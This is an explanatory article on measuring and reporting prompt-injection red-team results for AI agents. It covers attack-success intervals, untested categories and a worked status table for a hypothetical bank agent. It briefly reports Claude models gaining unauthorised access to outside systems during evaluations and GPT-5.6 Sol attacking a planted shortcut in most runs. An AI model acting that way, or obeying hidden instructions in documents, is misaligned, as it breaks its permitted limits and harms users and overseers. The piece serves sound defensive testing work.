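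The measured rate was 45%, with an interval from 26% to 66%. Borrowing from the other four categories would have made the bank confident about its worst one. Four results are too few to show how widely the rates can vary. A more careful model would account for this with a wider forecast, but its central estimate would still have been near 3%. The bigger problem is that users type the other four kinds of attack into the chat, while hidden instructions arrive in a document. Good results in the chat are therefore weak evidence of how the agent reads documents.

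Claude Mythos 5 had low attack-success rates in coding and computer use, but Anthropic measured a rate of 29.7% in the browser without safeguards. A forecast for the browser based on the other two categories would have been far too low.

Opus 5.5 held steady or improved on the routes that Anthropic reported but got worse on pasted text, so predicting its pasted-text result from those routes would have got the direction of change wrong. A forecast that treats progress on one route as a sign of progress on another can't account for training that helps on one and hurts on the other, as it did in early versions of this model.

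Estimating an untested category's attack-success rate from tested categories can also overstate the danger. Against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's sweep succeeded in 73.6% of scenarios outside the workspace group and 42.9% overall, which implies a rate of about 22% inside workspace. A forecast for workspace based on the other groups would have been more than three times that rate.

A forecast is more believable when the categories share an entry route and safeguards, and when the same attacker produced the results. It is reasonable to forecast the result for hidden instructions in Polish documents, since the team has tested the same attack in English, but a forecast for tool misuse would be much weaker because none of the five tested categories involves asking the agent to carry out a harmful action. An analyst should therefore start with a much flatter distribution for tool misuse, which brings the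 forecast back towards "anywhere from 0% to 100%".

### Categories that can't apply

Some untested categories pose no risk because the attack is impossible. If the bank's agent accepts only text, nobody can attack it with an audio file. The team should take that category off the list and note why, so that it doesn't lower the coverage figure.

A system's design can also rule out an attack that would otherwise apply. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of CaMeL, which resists injected text by design, so rewriting the injection can't test it. Testers would do better to check whether the software enforces the separation that the design depends on.

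The assumption that a harm can't happen in a particular setting may be false. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Someone listing the risks of those evaluations could easily have marked harm to outside systems as not applicable.

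The search for such incidents had a similar gap. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed another set with internet access, and when staff checked that set in August, they found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

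Anthropic had to search both sets of missed transcripts to learn that the fairly small one contained a serious incident and the far larger one contained nothing comparable. The same reasoning applies to untested categories of attack.

A good reason for removing a row is therefore one that somebody can check in the live product, such as the lack of an audio input. The reason stops applying when the product changes to include what was missing. If the bank adds voice calls next year, the audio row goes back on the list with zero attempts recorded.

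### Limited budgets and endless testing

No red team can test everything, since even a few axes produce thousands of combinations. If every untested combination is a risk, it may seem that testing can never end and that a developer who takes the argument seriously can never release anything.

An untested category should be described as unknown, but that label doesn't commit anyone to testing it. Whether to spend money on testing depends on how much harm an attack could do and how much a few attempts would reveal.

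A few attempts in an untested category usually reveal a lot. In the Bayesian example, ten failed attempts in each of the three untested categories lower the chance that at least one has an attack-success rate above 10% from 66% to 12%. Those 30 attempts are 7.5% of the number the team has already made. Another 30 direct requests would hardly narrow the interval for that category, which already runs from 0.8% to 5%. If attempts in the untested categories start to succeed instead, the bank has found a weakness with little extra testing.

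Severity can help a team decide which untested category to test first. Suppose the bank gives tool misuse a weight of 10, the same as data extraction, and gives long conversations and other languages a weight of 1 each. The severity-weighted mean over all eight categories could then be anywhere from 7.9% to 47.9%. Tool misuse alone accounts for 33 of the 40 points in that range, so it should come first, even if ten attempts there cost as much as 50 elsewhere.

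The worry about endless lists is stronger, because anyone can invent another category. Splitting a row makes sense only if there is some reason to expect different results in its parts, such as a different route into the system or a safeguard that works on one part and not the other. Without such a reason, the team can apply the row's overall results to each part and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

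Testing can also stop when no plausible result would change what the bank does. If the worst outcome in a row is a rude reply, the bank might release the agent whatever the rate is, so the row can stay untested and marked as unknown. But tool misuse could lead to unauthorised payments, so if the bank can't test for it before release, it can switch off the agent's ability to make payments until it has.

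## How should failures and untested categories be reported and acted on?

In its guidance on AI agents, OWASP tells teams to set minimum coverage criteria before they start, stating which layers of the system they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. Afterwards, they should list the threat categories they didn't test, because "coverage gaps are findings". For agents that retrieve documents, OWASP applies the same rule to each document source: "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety".

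In security work, a finding gets an entry in the report, an owner and a next step. An untested category should be treated as a finding too, so the bank's three untested categories belong in the same table as its 45% failure. A team should also set its minimum number of attempts before testing, because afterwards it can pick one that its log already meets. The bank could choose a minimum of 20 and report that five of its eight categories meet it, without mentioning that only three would meet a minimum of 30.

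### What other guidance asks for

The July draft of OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* has separate phases for reporting and remediation, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual. Teams report metrics such as attack-success rate, false-positive rate and pass@k (the counterpart of ASR@k), and pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it. They plan their tests by applying known lists of threats to a map of the system, which would also give them a denominator for coverage. But neither NeuralTrust's account nor OWASP's summary of the manual mentions reporting untested categories.

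Government guidance asks for less than OWASP's rule. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) makes reporting and improvement plans the last of three stages. In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. That is close to OWASP's rule, but the framework is voluntary, and an organisation can follow it without publishing anything. Neither NIST nor its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former US AI Safety Institute, is a regulator.

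The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for signatories that develop the most capable models. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, describing their evaluations and the results. The public gets at most a summary, from which developers may remove sensitive details. The code requires each of these developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It doesn't require a coverage figure or a list of untested attack categories.

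### A status for every category

Two labels, pass and fail, are too few. The bank needs five.

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Weak | The whole confidence interval is above the threshold, or a person has confirmed a success that caused critical harm |
| Held at the tested intensity | The whole interval is below the threshold |
| Too few attempts | The interval includes the threshold |
| Untested | The category has no scored attempts |
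| Not applicable | The attack is impossible in this product, for a stated reason that somebody can check |

The second half of the first rule covers harms too serious to judge by success rate. OWASP warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes only because they seldom occur in tests. If one of 1,000 attempts made the bank's agent send an unauthorised payment, the rate would be 0.1%, far below 10%, but the category would still count as weak.

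The phrase "held at the tested intensity" replaces "pass" because "pass" sounds permanent. The Strands Agents documentation similarly warns that "a clean run is not a safety certificate", because the result depends on the cases, the attack strategies and the judge.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how to report a zero. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking challenges and planted a tempting shortcut that a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI wrote beside the zero that the test gave limited evidence about other tasks because it involved only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. The test concerned the model's own conduct, with no attacker involved, but a red team can report its zeros the same way.

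If a manager accepts the risk of an untested category, its row should still read "untested", with the manager's name and a review date. OWASP similarly tells testers to set aside attacks whose risk the organisation would accept, but to keep them in case the context or the organisation's appetite for risk changes.

### The finished report

The bank's report opens with the details that apply to every row: the agent's version and settings, the judge, the dates, and the language, which was English for all 400 scored attempts. It then gives the attack-success rate, which was 5.5%, and the coverage, which was five of the eight listed categories, or three of eight when counting only those with at least 30 attempts. The table uses the earlier 10% threshold and treats attempts as independent.

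| Category | Attempts | Successes | 95% interval | Severity | Status | Owner | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in documents | 20 | 9 | 26% to 66% | High | Weak | Document engineers | Repair, then retest |
| Tool misuse | 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% | Critical | Untested | Payments team | Switch off payments until tested |
| Data extraction | 20 | 0 | 0% to 16% | Critical | Too few attempts | Data protection team | Try new goals and check access controls |
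| Long conversations | 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% | Low | Untested | Red team | Make ten attempts, then review |
| Other languages | 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% | Low | Untested | Red team | Find a judge who reads Polish |
| Role-play | 100 | 6 | 2.8% to 12.5% | Low | Too few attempts | Product manager | Accept until the next release |
| Encoded text | 60 | 3 | 1.7% to 13.7% | Low | Too few attempts | Product manager | Accept until the next release |
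| Direct requests | 200 | 4 | 0.8% to 5% | Low | Held at the tested intensity | Red team | Repeat after any change |
| Audio files | – | – | – | – | Not applicable: no audio input | Product manager | Restore the row if the bank adds voice calls |

The audio row is there for the record and doesn't count towards the eight.

The rows are in order of urgency. Ordering them by attack-success rate would put tool misuse at the bottom or leave it out. For agents, OWASP suggests basing severity on how far the agent can act on its own, whether the harm persists across sessions or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. An unauthorised payment is severe by the first and last of these criteria.

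An untested category needs an owner even more than a failure does. Engineers will probably start fixing a failure without much prompting, but they have nothing to fix when a category hasn't been tested. For example, the payments team owns the tool misuse category because it can set up the dummy accounts that the test requires.

### Starting from the taxonomy

A program that groups the log by category will produce five rows for the bank. The three untested categories have no log entries, so the program omits them without warning, and coverage appears to be five out of five. The program has to go through the taxonomy instead and look up each category in the log.

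```
for each category in the taxonomy:
    rows = scored attempts in the log with this category
    n = number of rows
    s = number of successes in rows

    if the category has a checked reason for not applying:
        status = "not applicable: " + reason
    else if n = 0:
        interval = 0% to 100%
        status = "untested"
    else:
        interval = wilson(s, n)
        if all of interval > threshold or a person confirmed critical harm:
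            status = "weak"
        else if all of interval < threshold:
            status = "held at the tested intensity"
        else:
            status = "too few attempts"

    add the category and its status to the report

if the log has a category that is not in the taxonomy:
    stop and show an error
```

The final check catches misspelled or incorrect category names. Without it, if someone logged 20 attempts under "tool abuse" instead of "tool misuse", the report would omit those attempts and show tool misuse as untested.

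The same mistake is easy to make in a SQL database query. A LEFT JOIN from the taxonomy to the log keeps the empty categories, but COUNT(*) gives each of them one attempt because it counts the blank row that the join created. Counting the attempt identifier gives the correct zero. A filter that removes errored attempts can also delete the blank rows if it comes after the join, so it belongs in the join condition.

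Software that summarises results may also leave out untested categories. Strands Agents' toolkit can list the number of attacks and the share defended for each risk category, but it summarises only attacks that ran, so a team has to add the untested categories from its own list.

### Dividing the next 200 attempts

Suppose the bank can pay for 200 more attempts. A reasonable plan would be:

| Work | Attempts | Result if every attempt fails |
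|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, after the repair | 45 | Interval of 0% to 9.6% from the 36 new attacks |
| Data extraction | 50 | Interval narrows from 0–16% to about 0–5% |
| Tool misuse | 35 | Interval of 0% to 9.9% |
| Long conversations | 35 | Interval of 0% to 9.9% |
| Other languages | 35 | Interval of 0% to 9.9% |

If no attempts succeed, 35 is the smallest number of independent attempts that puts the whole Wilson interval below the 10% threshold, so a category can then move straight from "untested" to "held at the tested intensity". The 35 attempts should pursue different goals rather than repeat one prompt.

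The team has to wait for the repair before making the 45 attempts at hidden instructions. If it made them now and the rate stayed near 45%, the interval would narrow to about 33–57%, and the category would be weak either way. After the repair, the team replays the nine documents that worked and tries 36 new ones. Only the new ones count toward the rate, because the team chose the other nine based on their earlier success.

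One rerun in which the attack fails isn't enough to verify a repair, though Strands Agents' documentation treats a case that changes from breached to defended as verification. An attack that works 45% of the time fails on a single rerun 55% of the time, even if the engineers have changed nothing. The chance that it fails every time drops to about 5% only after five reruns. The bank's nine replays are better evidence as a group, because if each still had a 45% chance of working, all nine would fail only about once in 200 times.

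For data extraction, 50 more attempts are far too few to show that the system meets the bank's limit of one leak in 12,000. OWASP recommends a more direct check: query the document index with one customer's credentials and see whether it returns another customer's records. If it does, the system has failed, even if the model would have declined to show them. For tool misuse, OWASP would have testers send forbidden commands straight to the system that controls access, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions gives no protection once an attacker has overridden them. Neither check is an attack on the model, so the results should not count toward the attack-success rate, though these checks may still be the most useful work in the round.

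The team should test the untested categories in stages, starting with ten attempts in each. If three of the first ten succeed in a category, the confidence interval for the attack-success rate is already about 11–60%, and the system is weak there. The other 25 attempts are then more useful after the team fixes the weakness.

This plan leaves out role-play and encoded text, which remain undecided. If role-play kept succeeding 6% of the time, the team would need about 120 more attempts to bring the whole interval below 10%. That would use more than half the round on a low-severity category while tool misuse has no data.

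### Retesting after a change

A status applies only to the version of the target that was tested, and it can get worse in the next. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-thinking scored 0.998 for robustness to known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, so the share of attacks that worked rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%. Anyone who had dropped the test after the first score would have missed the increase.

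OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models score too well on it for the results to be useful, and it now relies on attacks from its automated red team. That makes sense for comparing new models, but an old test takes little effort to run, and a team can keep using it to detect regressions after it stops being useful for comparison. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks, checking new models against those found in earlier rounds.

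A model can improve in one category while getting worse in another. Claude Mythos 5.1 became more resistant to indirect prompt injection, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong. But Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Plain harmful requests are the oldest category on most lists, and a rushed team might well have skipped testing them.

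New safeguards can be just as uneven. OpenAI measured how often agents caused unintended harm in realistic office tasks, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but service disruption rose from 0.8% to 1.0%. The small rise may be noise, but a bank that added such a policy and retested only payments would have no reason to assume the policy had helped elsewhere.

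New tools can make a successful attack more severe, even if the success rate stays the same. If the bank's agent becomes able to close accounts, a hidden instruction that used to produce a strange reply could now close an account.

Repeating every test after every small change would be too expensive. The bank could run a short set of attacks across all eight categories each time, and repeat the full tests only in the categories the change affects. A new model affects all eight categories. OWASP's minimum is to rerun the tests before deployment and to review the choice of attacks as methods improve. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind goes further and continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

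Many teams build the short set from attacks that worked, as both NeuralTrust and Strands Agents recommend. For the bank, that set would contain 22 attacks, none of them for data extraction, because no data-extraction attack has worked yet. It would miss a new leak in the category where one would do the most harm. The team should add some of the best failed attempts, along with a few attacks for each new category. The set also needs harmless requests, because an agent that refused every uploaded document would resist every hidden instruction but be useless.

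A status can go out of date even if the target stays the same, because attackers improve. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which tests attacks on agents doing office work, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in that claim, but if the claim is right, every earlier attack-success rate of zero for that model reflected the attacks that testers had chosen.

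### What developers publish

In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 had results for four settings: tool use, coding, computer use and the browser. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had results for one setting, connectors. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant but published no attack-success rate. Meta had no comparable card for a model. It had tested its separate protective software on a public benchmark, where the software cut the attack-success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

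The published figures were hard to compare because Anthropic's attackers adapted to the model, while OpenAI used attacks it already knew. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in the browser. OpenAI's score of 0.963 means that about 3.7% of attacks worked, but this lower rate doesn't show that its model was safer.

VentureBeat's comparison is now out of date, particularly for OpenAI and Google.

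| Developer | Settings with results in VentureBeat's comparison | Later disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four | Separate results for coding, computer use and the browser in the Opus 5 card; a weakness to pasted text in the Opus 5.5 card |
| OpenAI | One | Separate results for direct and indirect attacks; an outside test covering coding, tool use and computer use |
| Google | None | Results for a general attacker and for one restricted technique, in the Gemini 4 Argon report |

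OpenAI has changed the most. Its September card for GPT-6 Astra reports 99.79% resistance to indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% resistance to direct attacks. Gray Swan also tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. A reader who saw only the internal result might think indirect injection was nearly solved.

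Comparing rates across cards is still risky. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports an attack-success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for Sol, while OpenAI's card reports 27.0%. The two tests may have used different attacks or different versions of the model. The gap is large enough to change some model rankings.

Anthropic has kept its section on prompt injection in newer cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card heading by heading, including one on prompt injection in agents. Google's new figures come from the test of Gemini 3.8 Flash described earlier.

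Outside testers fill some of the gaps, but unevenly. In late November, Gray Swan's public tracker listed 16 evaluation results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer who counted only the bad results would bias the comparison against Astra, which had twice as many results as Neon.

VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a setting as untested if the developer has published no rate for it. That is a good rule for buyers, who have no evidence to rely on, but the developer may have tested the setting without publishing the result. Google, for example, was already running continuous attacks on Gemini in 2025. A comparison of developers should therefore mark these settings "not published" and use "untested" only when the developer has confirmed that it didn't test them.

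### The case against publishing gaps

Inside the bank, the people responsible for the agent need the whole table. The harder question is how much of it outsiders should see.

A public list of gaps could help attackers. If the bank announced that nobody had tested tool misuse, criminals might start there and find a weakness before the red team did. The risk is serious, partly because criminals may have more time than the bank.

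But reporting an untested category helps criminals less than reporting a measured failure. A criminal who reads that hidden instructions work 45% of the time knows what to try, while one who reads that tool misuse is untested still has to find out whether any attack works. Criminals can also try all eight categories without the report. Developers who publish success rates already reveal more useful information than a list of untested categories would. The danger is greatest when a gap is critical, easy to reach and still open, so the bank should close such a gap or switch off the feature before publishing anything.

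The second objection is that if customers punish a company for publishing its failures, its rivals will learn to test less or keep quiet. A company that tests more settings, with stronger attackers, will usually find more failures. Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest figure VentureBeat found that spring, while Google had no figure to criticise.

VentureBeat argues that the high figure is an asset because it gives buyers something solid to plan around. This argument will persuade a careful security team more readily than a customer who sees a headline. Buyers can do more by sending every supplier the same list of settings and leaving the unanswered cells visible. If they treat a blank as anything from 0% to 100%, a supplier that reports nothing no longer looks better than one that reports 31.5%. They also need to ask for the number of attempts and the type of attacker, because a supplier could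 otherwise report 0% in every cell after trying a handful of old prompts. VentureBeat suggests that contracts require that the supplier has tested with an attacker who adapts and that someone outside the company has tried to break the product.

Making the status public and restricting the detail resolves most of the remaining conflict. Gray Swan publishes its results but keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is public in redacted form and has a section on the scope of the redactions, so readers at least know something is missing.

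The bank could do the same at three levels. The public would see each category's status, the number of attempts and the date. Business customers and regulators would also see the success rates, the severities and the planned repairs, under a confidentiality agreement. Only the engineers and the reviewers who check the judge would see the attacks.

Some gaps may still need a delay before publication. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software commonly give the owner a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. A similar deadline would suit the bank's untested critical categories. It would give the payments team time to test tool misuse and keep that category from going untested indefinitely.
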